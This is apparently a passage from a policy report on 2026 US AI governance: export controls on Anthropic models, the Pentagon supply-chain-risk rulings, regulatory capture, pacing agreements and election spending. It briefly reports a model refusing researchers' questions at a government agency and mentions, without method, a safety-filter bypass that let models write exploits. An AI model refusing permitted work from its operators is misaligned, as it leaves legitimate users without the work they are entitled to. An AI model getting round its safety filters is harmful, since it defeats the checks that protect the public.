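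Both grounds are open to doubt. The regulation on military intelligence concerns listed countries, but the order also covered customers in Canada and Britain. Nor is it clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally does not, and Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to change that.

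Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument in more detail. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. The government could reply that enough answers would let a foreign company copy the model through distillation, which Anthropic has often warned about. The essay responds that programmers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the finished program that a computer runs, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. The order was probably easier to defend where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees with direct access to the weights.

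A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew it by the end of the month, after 18 days in force. A government that uses short-lived, private orders may seldom have to defend them in court.

Other departments did not have to approve it either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export office, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon sells access to Anthropic's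 models through its cloud and also builds its own models. If one company's report can lead to the withdrawal of another's product, rivals do check one another, but only through a government that does not have to publish its reasons.

It is uncertain whether the order prevented any misuse. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and reported that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If so, this bypass added almost no risk. The government had less reason than the company to be reassured, since a bypass that is harmless in one case may point to a worse one. But the government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders judge, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

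The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this gave more than 100 American companies and federal agencies access. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Sobhan reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments.

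Anthropic's list of commitments was longer. It promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, advance copies of its reports on threats, teams of staff to work on "shared government priorities", and a significant amount of computing for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but stops more harmless coding requests than before. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a standard for scoring the severity of bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic invited others to join, but smaller developers may have to meet a standard they did not help to draft.

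The state and Anthropic were opponents for 18 days and then became closer partners than before. Bove calls this an "uneasy truce" and suggests that Anthropic had reasons beyond its federal contracts to make peace, since it was preparing to go public. A company with one product and no reserves would have been in an even weaker position.

The episode counts against the idea that leading AI companies are already beyond control, since a single letter took Anthropic's best products off the market. But the power Anthropic lost went to one executive department, and courts and Congress had no part in the decision. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his office has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the officially voluntary procedure in the June order.

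### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier. In February the government wanted fewer limits on its own use of a model, whereas in June it wanted to keep a model from other people.

Anthropic and the Department of War had worked closely together. Amodei (2026) claims in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build special versions for national security customers. The military used the models for intelligence analysis and planning operations, among other things. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

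The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this "a simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Amodei refused. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March the secretary of war designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

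Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its own model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

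Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. Judge Lin read the law before her as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive, and she found none. The appeals court read its law as requiring only that the secretary's judgement be reasonable. The government had shown that Anthropic's model refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the company had said a possible operation would breach its terms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was what the company does, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was not meant to cover honest and open enforcement of restrictions.

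The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander cannot rely on software that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and that an elected government should not need a private company's approval for lawful military action. Anthropic agrees in principle, and has written that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. But the evidence about a particular operation, which the court accepted, makes that distinction seem less clear than the company suggests.

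The opposing argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the user is also the first to interpret the law. Courts and legislators usually learn about a secret surveillance programme late, if at all, and a supplier that builds its refusal into the product can act earlier. But this gives a private company a say in national security without a mandate from voters, and its next chief executive may have worse judgement or lack Amodei's scruples. People who trust courts and Congress to catch abuses in time will side with the Pentagon. Others may accept a corporate veto as a poor substitute for that oversight.

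If the appeals ruling stands, a company can lose Pentagon business because it openly enforces limits on its product, while a competitor that accepts any lawful use runs no such risk. Over time the military's suppliers would be the companies with the fewest objections, whether there were three developers or ten. The ruling does not stop Anthropic from working with other federal agencies, though, and it may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings by its smaller panels in three major cases since 2018.

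Anthropic was cooperating with the government and in conflict with it at the same time. While the Pentagon was removing the company's models from its own work, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations with help from Anthropic's engineers. A company can resist the state on one contract while strengthening it through another. Government and industry are therefore not simply a single alliance, but this is little reassurance to anyone worried about state power, since the offensive work continued throughout.

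### The accord of September 2026

The president and the heads of six leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling. The accord comes closest to the alliance that critics describe. The state and the companies were plainly allies here, since the president could point to action on safety without asking Congress for a law, and the companies could show that they were acting while avoiding duties a court could enforce.

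The accord is a voluntary, one-page document that gives the companies no legal privilege and the president no new authority, so it is weak evidence that power has become uncheckable. How others use it could matter. If government buyers or insurers began to ask for the outside audits that the accord promises, every smaller company would have to pay to meet a standard that six large companies had accepted. If Congress treated the accord as a reason not to legislate, the executive and the companies would be left supervising each other.

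A more immediate concern is that the review framework finished in August is confidential. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it, and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models. Unless the framework is published, voters and rivals cannot judge whether it favours anyone, and that judgement is left to the officials and companies who made it, whose power the critics want checked.

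### When concentration might be the lesser evil

Some people who worry about misuse deliberately accept concentration of power, which this report has so far treated as a drawback. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is about future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that a few governments must monopolise the most dangerous abilities, and it invites readers to challenge the argument.

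The argument starts from the claim that advanced AI will make some weapons both cheap and offence-dominant. One such weapon is enough, because defences against the others would not stop it. The essay's examples are misaligned superintelligence and mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, against which antibiotics and ordinary outbreak plans might fail. This is a forecast about abilities that no public model has, and it may be wrong. A pandemic can kill millions without defeating any army, so one commenter's objection that bioweapons are slow and no terrorist cell could defeat an army misses the danger. It would be better to ask for evidence about each weapon separately. Software flaws can be repaired, so cyberattack is a poor example of a permanently offence-dominant capability, and biology is a much stronger one.

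The essay next argues that defence cannot keep up, because a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack while an attacker needs only one, and starting two pandemics at once is cheaper than preparing for both. It claims that spending on defence must therefore grow exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, but gives no derivation. If each kind of threat costs the same to defend against, spending grows in proportion to the number of threats, and some measures, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, work against several. The imbalance can still be severe. Twenty defences at $5 billion each cost $100 billion, while an attacker who finds a twenty-first method might spend $10 million.

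Deterrence becomes less reliable as more people have the weapon. If each holder independently has a one in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with 1,000. Many of those holders would be terrorists or groups that nobody can identify, and the threat of retaliation would not deter them. This is the strongest step in the argument, and critics rarely answer it directly.

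From there the essay concludes that a central authority must act early, before falling training costs put the ability within everyone's reach, and must be strong enough to stop others from building it. Ordinary people would still use AI, but only versions that the authority had restricted or monitored. Acting early is right in principle, because a developer can't recall published weights. The reasoning supports restricting particular abilities, but it does not show that the same few people must control all advanced AI and all the income from it. Having few models also doesn't require having few people in charge of them. A legislature could control even a single model, at least formally, and a court could review its use.

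Finally, the essay claims that people would probably be all right under such a monopoly. AI would make goods so cheap that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life for a small fraction of their wealth. More generous rulers with terrible weapons of their own could deter the others from getting rid of the rest of humanity, as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States. The commenter answers that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, often more than they enjoy helping them. He argues that the North Korean example counts against the essay's claim, because the weapons protect a regime whose citizens have nothing comparable to use against it.

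His own remedy is to keep dangerous weapons widespread. He argues that ordinary people gained political influence once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and that they need a similar threat in future. The analogy is weak because a pandemic, unlike a gun, can't be aimed at an oppressor. People would find it hard to bargain over taxes or the right to vote with a threat that would kill them and their neighbours. Hadshar's account, in which most people's leverage comes mainly from their labour, offers a different way to keep rulers dependent on citizens.

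The disagreement becomes easier to see if one compares the risks. Let m be the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack if the capability spreads, and c the chance if a few people control it. Let t be the extra yearly chance that those few escape all checks. If A is the harm of the attack and B the harm of unchecked rule, concentration is the lesser evil when

(m − c) × A > t × B

If m is 2 per cent, c is 0.2 per cent and t is 1 per cent, concentration is better as long as unchecked rule is less than 1.8 times as bad as the attack. That may well be true if the rule lasts a few decades and the attack kills a large part of humanity, but it may not be if AI soldiers and officials who never refuse an order let a regime last for centuries.

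The result depends heavily on the estimate of c, and the monopoly in the essay is far stricter than anything in force in 2026. Vetted access and American release reviews delay an attacker by about half a year, until a downloadable model catches up. If they reduce the yearly risk of an attack only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent while t stays at 1 per cent, concentration is justified only if unchecked rule is less than a fifth as bad as the attack. But t may also be much smaller under existing controls, because they give a few companies a temporary lead rather than a monopoly. Even so, anyone who defends those controls with the offence-dominance argument has to show that they keep the weapon from attackers. A monopoly strict enough to do that would need China's agreement and close supervision of chips around the world, and it would give far more power to the governments that ran it.

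## Accusations of regulatory capture and how to test them

A rule can entrench the leading AI companies even if nobody intended it to. People who allege regulatory capture also claim that the companies deliberately steered the rule and that the result harmed the public. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. Antitrust officials, left-wing researchers and conservative magazines have made similar charges against the leading developers as a group. If a company would profit from a rule, that is a good reason to look closely, but it doesn't prove either part of the accusation.

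### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He thought that established industries often prefer barriers to entry, such as licences, to subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share. Customers seldom resist because each loses so little. If a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and brings five firms $40 million each, the firms will hire lobbyists and most customers will never notice. The textbook case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) points out that the board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

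Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars had become too quick to find capture. They define it as an industry repeatedly diverting regulation from the public interest through its own intent and action. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule departed from it in the industry's favour, and show what the industry did to cause this. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule, and weak if the rule still does some good but less than it should. They also point out that an industry can capture a regulator by getting rules weakened, as well as by getting barriers to entry put in place.

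Other writers use the term more loosely. Goanta et al. (2026), in *Brainrot*, apply it to regulation that serves any specific group at the public's expense, and do not require intent. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) includes intellectual dominance, as when officials depend on the industry's experts and come to share their views. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not be corrupt. Intellectual dominance is a danger in a field where the companies employ most of the experts, but it leaves little evidence that an outsider could check. The stricter definition is therefore fairer for an accusation against a named company.

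Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy what capture would look like in their field, and published the results in 2024 as *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Sacks fears nearly the opposite, that Anthropic will get too much regulation. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials consider at all, as a channel of influence. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control over information. These are opinions from a small group, and they do not show that the influence worked.

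Alliances between believers and profiteers are usually called "bootleggers and Baptists" coalitions, after a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. He observed that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Neither group's motives determined whether the laws were good policy. AI policy has similar coalitions. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September 2026 that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

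### Four questions

Four questions separate capture from its lookalikes:

1. Did the firm seek the rule?
2. Would the rule bind the firm itself?
3. Does the rule raise rivals' costs more than the firm's own?
4. Does the rule serve the public less well than a feasible alternative?

Capture in the strict sense requires that the firm sought the rule and that a feasible alternative would serve the public better. If the rule burdens rivals more but the firm never sought it, the advantage is accidental. Google and Facebook, for example, gained market share in the first week of the GDPR, although large technology companies had lobbied to soften the law. If a firm sought a rule that helps it but no feasible alternative would serve the public better, its belief in the rule happens to match its financial interest.

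The second question is mainly useful when the answer is no, because a firm that wants duties only for others has revealed its self-interest. A yes is weak evidence of good faith, since a rule that binds every firm can still hurt rivals more. The third question matters less when a firm is trying to weaken a rule, because the firm gains just by avoiding the cost of complying.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Industry leaders do call for regulation that they expect to survive. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. The law bound Philip Morris too, but it restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more, and made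 it harder to launch new products than to keep selling existing ones. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Health groups also supported the law, because the realistic alternative was no federal control of tobacco. The law entrenched Philip Morris but was probably still worth passing.

The fourth question causes most of the difficulty in AI cases because the answer depends on how likely serious misuse is. Someone who thinks the danger is small will judge almost any burdensome rule to be worse than no rule. Two people can therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether to call it capture.

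### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. A month later *Time* magazine published documents obtained from the European Commission showing that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act. One draft could have treated general-purpose models as "high-risk" whatever customers did with them. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not make general-purpose models high-risk by default, but it placed some separate duties on their makers.

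Critics saw hypocrisy, but supporting a licence for a few extremely capable models is compatible with opposing heavy duties for every general-purpose model. OpenAI still does poorly on the test when it is applied to the European law. The company sought a change that would have moved the burden from itself to the firms that built products on its model, many of them small. A feasible alternative existed, because Parliament adopted one. It is less clear whether OpenAI caused the change, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing.

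The evidence is weaker for the charge that Altman wanted a licence to keep rivals out. He did seek a licensing rule that would have bound OpenAI, but he asked Congress to spare smaller companies and published no draft. By May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company counting on a licence to protect it from competitors is unlikely to have campaigned against one. The record is consistent with OpenAI welcoming regulation when it was distant, then resisting it as it came closer.

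### State laws and federal pre-emption

California's two bills on frontier AI offer a better test, because companies had to take positions on specific legislation. They split again over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025, defeated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Opposed it |
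| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Had asked for federal law to override state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed it | Criticised state-by-state rules | Supported it |

Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 weakened the bill. The company wanted to remove a proposed state agency and the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred, and legislators agreed to much of this. A company seeking a barrier to entry would have wanted a strong bill. SB 1047 and SB 53 also both exempted nearly all small developers. SB 53 did suit Anthropic, which already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires. But any advantage this gave Anthropic was over large rivals that had not published a framework, and they could afford to write one.

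Pre-emption is harder to judge. A single national rule helps newcomers, who would otherwise pay for legal advice state by state. If each state's law costs $200,000 to comply with, ten of them cost $2 million, which is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for a large company. But freezing state laws without a national replacement relieves every developer of duties and leaves the public with fewer protections. The Senate rejected the ten-year freeze by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and an attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

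That December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and legislators from both parties objected. The most recent proposals are more modest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after publishing a draft that would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been reworking the act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. This narrower override is a feasible alternative for the fourth question, so a company that still insists on a complete override has to explain why states should not be allowed to require more.

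### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects Sacks's statements. In May 2025 he accepted that worries about superintelligence and job losses were legitimate, but said that Anthropic kept publishing the most sensational version of them and must have an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

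According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks attributed the idea to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

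*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August the investor Gavin Baker claimed on Sacks's podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker attributed this to people he trusted. Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. No one has produced a recording or a named witness, so the alleged remark is not yet evidence of anything.

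Amodei answered the charge of capture in a long post. He said that everything depended on what a rule contained, and that it was too simple to regard all regulation as capture or all of it as protection for ordinary people. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", with exemptions for firms below set thresholds for revenue, training spending or capability. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and said that open models only partly solve this.

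The record supports him on the exemptions. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Townhall warns that under an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. But a threshold like the one in Anthropic's framework would exempt the start-ups below it.

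Exempting start-ups does not settle the third question, because companies just above the exemption threshold are also rivals. If the audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August, and 3.3 per cent for a challenger with revenue of $600 million. That larger share is unlikely to stop a company of that size. The bigger risk is that Congress creates the regulator without the exemptions, which the record so far does not show Anthropic asking for.

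Sacks's claim about fear-mongering is about sincerity, and outsiders can test that only by looking at what a company gave up. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general sale and lost Pentagon business over its terms of use. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) notes the irony that a company calling for oversight became a target of it. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) suggests a less innocent reading, that showing officials what Mythos could do was itself the lobbying. Alberto cites a New York Times report that the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its planned order in advance. He infers that other developers were left out, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if Mythos was a lobbying tool, its abilities were genuine, since Epoch AI's independent analysis supported part of Anthropic's claim.

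Some of Anthropic's investors also fund the movement that wants AI regulated. Townhall names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and says that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. In Yandle's terms, they could be both Baptists and bootleggers, since they support regulation on moral grounds and could profit from it. However, both men were funding work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed, so their belief that AI is dangerous can't have started as a cover for the investment. That belief could still be wrong, and the investment now gives them a financial reason not to notice.

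Some accusations rest only on motive. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asks readers to be wary of Amodei's proposals because he has so much money at stake. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and its associates control the institutions on which regulation would rely, and cites marriages, friendships and shared donors. Such connections are a reason for conflict-of-interest rules and are relevant to who should evaluate the models, but they do not show that anyone has bent a rule.

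### A draft bill and a secret framework

The strongest evidence against Anthropic suggests that it favours a rule that is too light, rather than one that is too heavy. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* gives the terms. Officials could stop a model only where they could foresee an imminent disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

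Four months earlier, Amodei had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block any release that tests showed to be unacceptably risky. The private text set a much higher bar for blocking a release. It would also probably have prevented a repeat of the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

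*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a milder verdict from Charlie Bullock of LawAI. Bullock found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He added that a sensible person might want to limit those powers if a president disliked a particular AI company. That is a serious point after the events of 2026, and it justifies sending the decision to a judge, but it does not explain the billion-dollar threshold or the override of state laws.

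Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text translated the company's published ideas for legislators and left out some of what it wanted. He said that Anthropic would narrow the pre-emption clause, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms the promised revision. The answers to the first and fourth questions are yes, because Anthropic sought the rule and a stronger bill was already before Congress. Congress has not enacted the draft, so the record shows only an attempt to shape a law. Sacks could fairly cite the draft as proof that Anthropic looks after itself, but not that it wants a heavy regulator to crush its competitors.

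A similar problem affects the government's confidential framework for reviewing models. By late July the White House had sent a draft to the frontier companies for comment, according to a report by The Information cited by Lau and colleagues. Regulators everywhere consult the companies they regulate, but usually in public and alongside everyone else. Here, outsiders cannot compare the drafts to see whether the companies' comments changed anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues more broadly in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that most work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry, and that official interest in extreme risks ended up tying governments more closely to the companies. The secret framework fits that description. This does not prove that the companies changed the text in their favor, but the government could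 publish the framework with little effort.

### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He conceded that some of this was "legally challenging, and will require government support". The obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a promise to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

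Sacks replied the next day. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they held a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, and accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made the charge at length. It compared the plan with Depression-era proposals by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for the government to organise industries into associations. It also argued that AI companies lose money by racing and would save a great deal by stopping together.

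Suppose that two developers share revenue of $100 billion a year, and that racing costs each of them an extra $30 billion. If only one races, it takes $90 billion of the revenue. The first company's profits, in billions, are then:

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 20 | 60 |
| It slows down | 10 | 50 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both slow down than if both race. An agreement to slow down would add $30 billion to each company's profit even if there were no danger, so it is reasonable to suspect a cartel. But if the danger is real, neither company will slow down for long by itself, because it would earn more by racing. A company that wants a cartel and one that fears the danger face the same payoffs, so we cannot tell from the payoffs which one is proposing the deal.

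The terms of an agreement are more revealing. Raising prices or dividing up customers has nothing to do with safety. Limiting only the training of more dangerous models might, although customers would still wait longer for better products. When the members of a cartel hold back, competitors outside it normally gain, so a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would help Google, Meta and every start-up to catch up. The critics' two charges, that pacing is a cartel and that it crushes competitors, can both be true only if a law also slows the outsiders. Amodei wants a law that covers every American frontier company, which would include the large rivals but not the start-ups.

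Sacks's own advice also has this problem. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", and such an agreement between competitors is subject to scrutiny under the Sherman Act. A company can slow down alone to some extent, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. In the example, though, the company that slows down alone loses half its profit.

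Antitrust officials have mostly sided with the sceptics. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation and pointed to a 2014 policy statement on sharing technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

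Lawyers who favour cooperation worry about that gap. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may deter joint testing and information sharing that would benefit everyone. An article on Lawfare suggests that, without any new law, the agencies could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it outright.

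Companies did seek special treatment. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, found that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay drew wide attention to the subject. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

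A broad antitrust exemption does badly on the four questions. The companies sought it, it would free them from a duty instead of binding them, and there are better alternatives. The Justice Department already lets companies submit a specific plan and learn whether it would object. Congress could also set the pace by law, so the companies would need no agreement. They may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to campaign jointly for legislation, in a case about railways that had campaigned against lorry firms. The record supports the critics' objection to a broad exemption, but it does not show that a cartel exists, since no company has published or admitted to an agreement on pace.

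### Money in the 2026 elections

Both camps spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main networks.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules |
| Backers include | Anthropic, Amodei | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
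| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winning candidates | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The second group's success rate overstates its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The two networks opposed each other directly in the congressional race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Spending on this scale did not reliably secure a win, even for the side that spent more.

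The first question has the same answer for both camps, since each spent these sums seeking the laws it wanted. The spending also makes it harder to portray the contest as a safety movement with no money facing a rich industry. But the Anthropic-backed group helped to elect candidates including Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills and whose laws bind Anthropic, whereas Leading the Future's donors were paying to avoid legal duties.

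The networks' reported spending leaves out a good deal. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026) explains that Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm that can pay for advertisements without naming its donors. The New York Times reported that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million gift in September.

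### What the critics stand to gain

The people who accuse Anthropic of self-interest have financial interests too. Sacks and Baker are investors. Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that would have to pay to comply with any rule reaching small developers, and that save money by building on cheap open models. Meta and Nvidia had a commercial stake in the open-weight letter they signed in July. These interests don't make the critics wrong, just as Anthropic's valuation doesn't make Amodei wrong.

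Sacks has an additional conflict of interest because he chairs the president's council of science advisers, which gives his views some official weight. Ferguson, Khan and the AI Now Institute have no comparable commercial stake, so their objections deserve more attention than his. They also focus on exemptions and voluntary arrangements, where the record is strongest.

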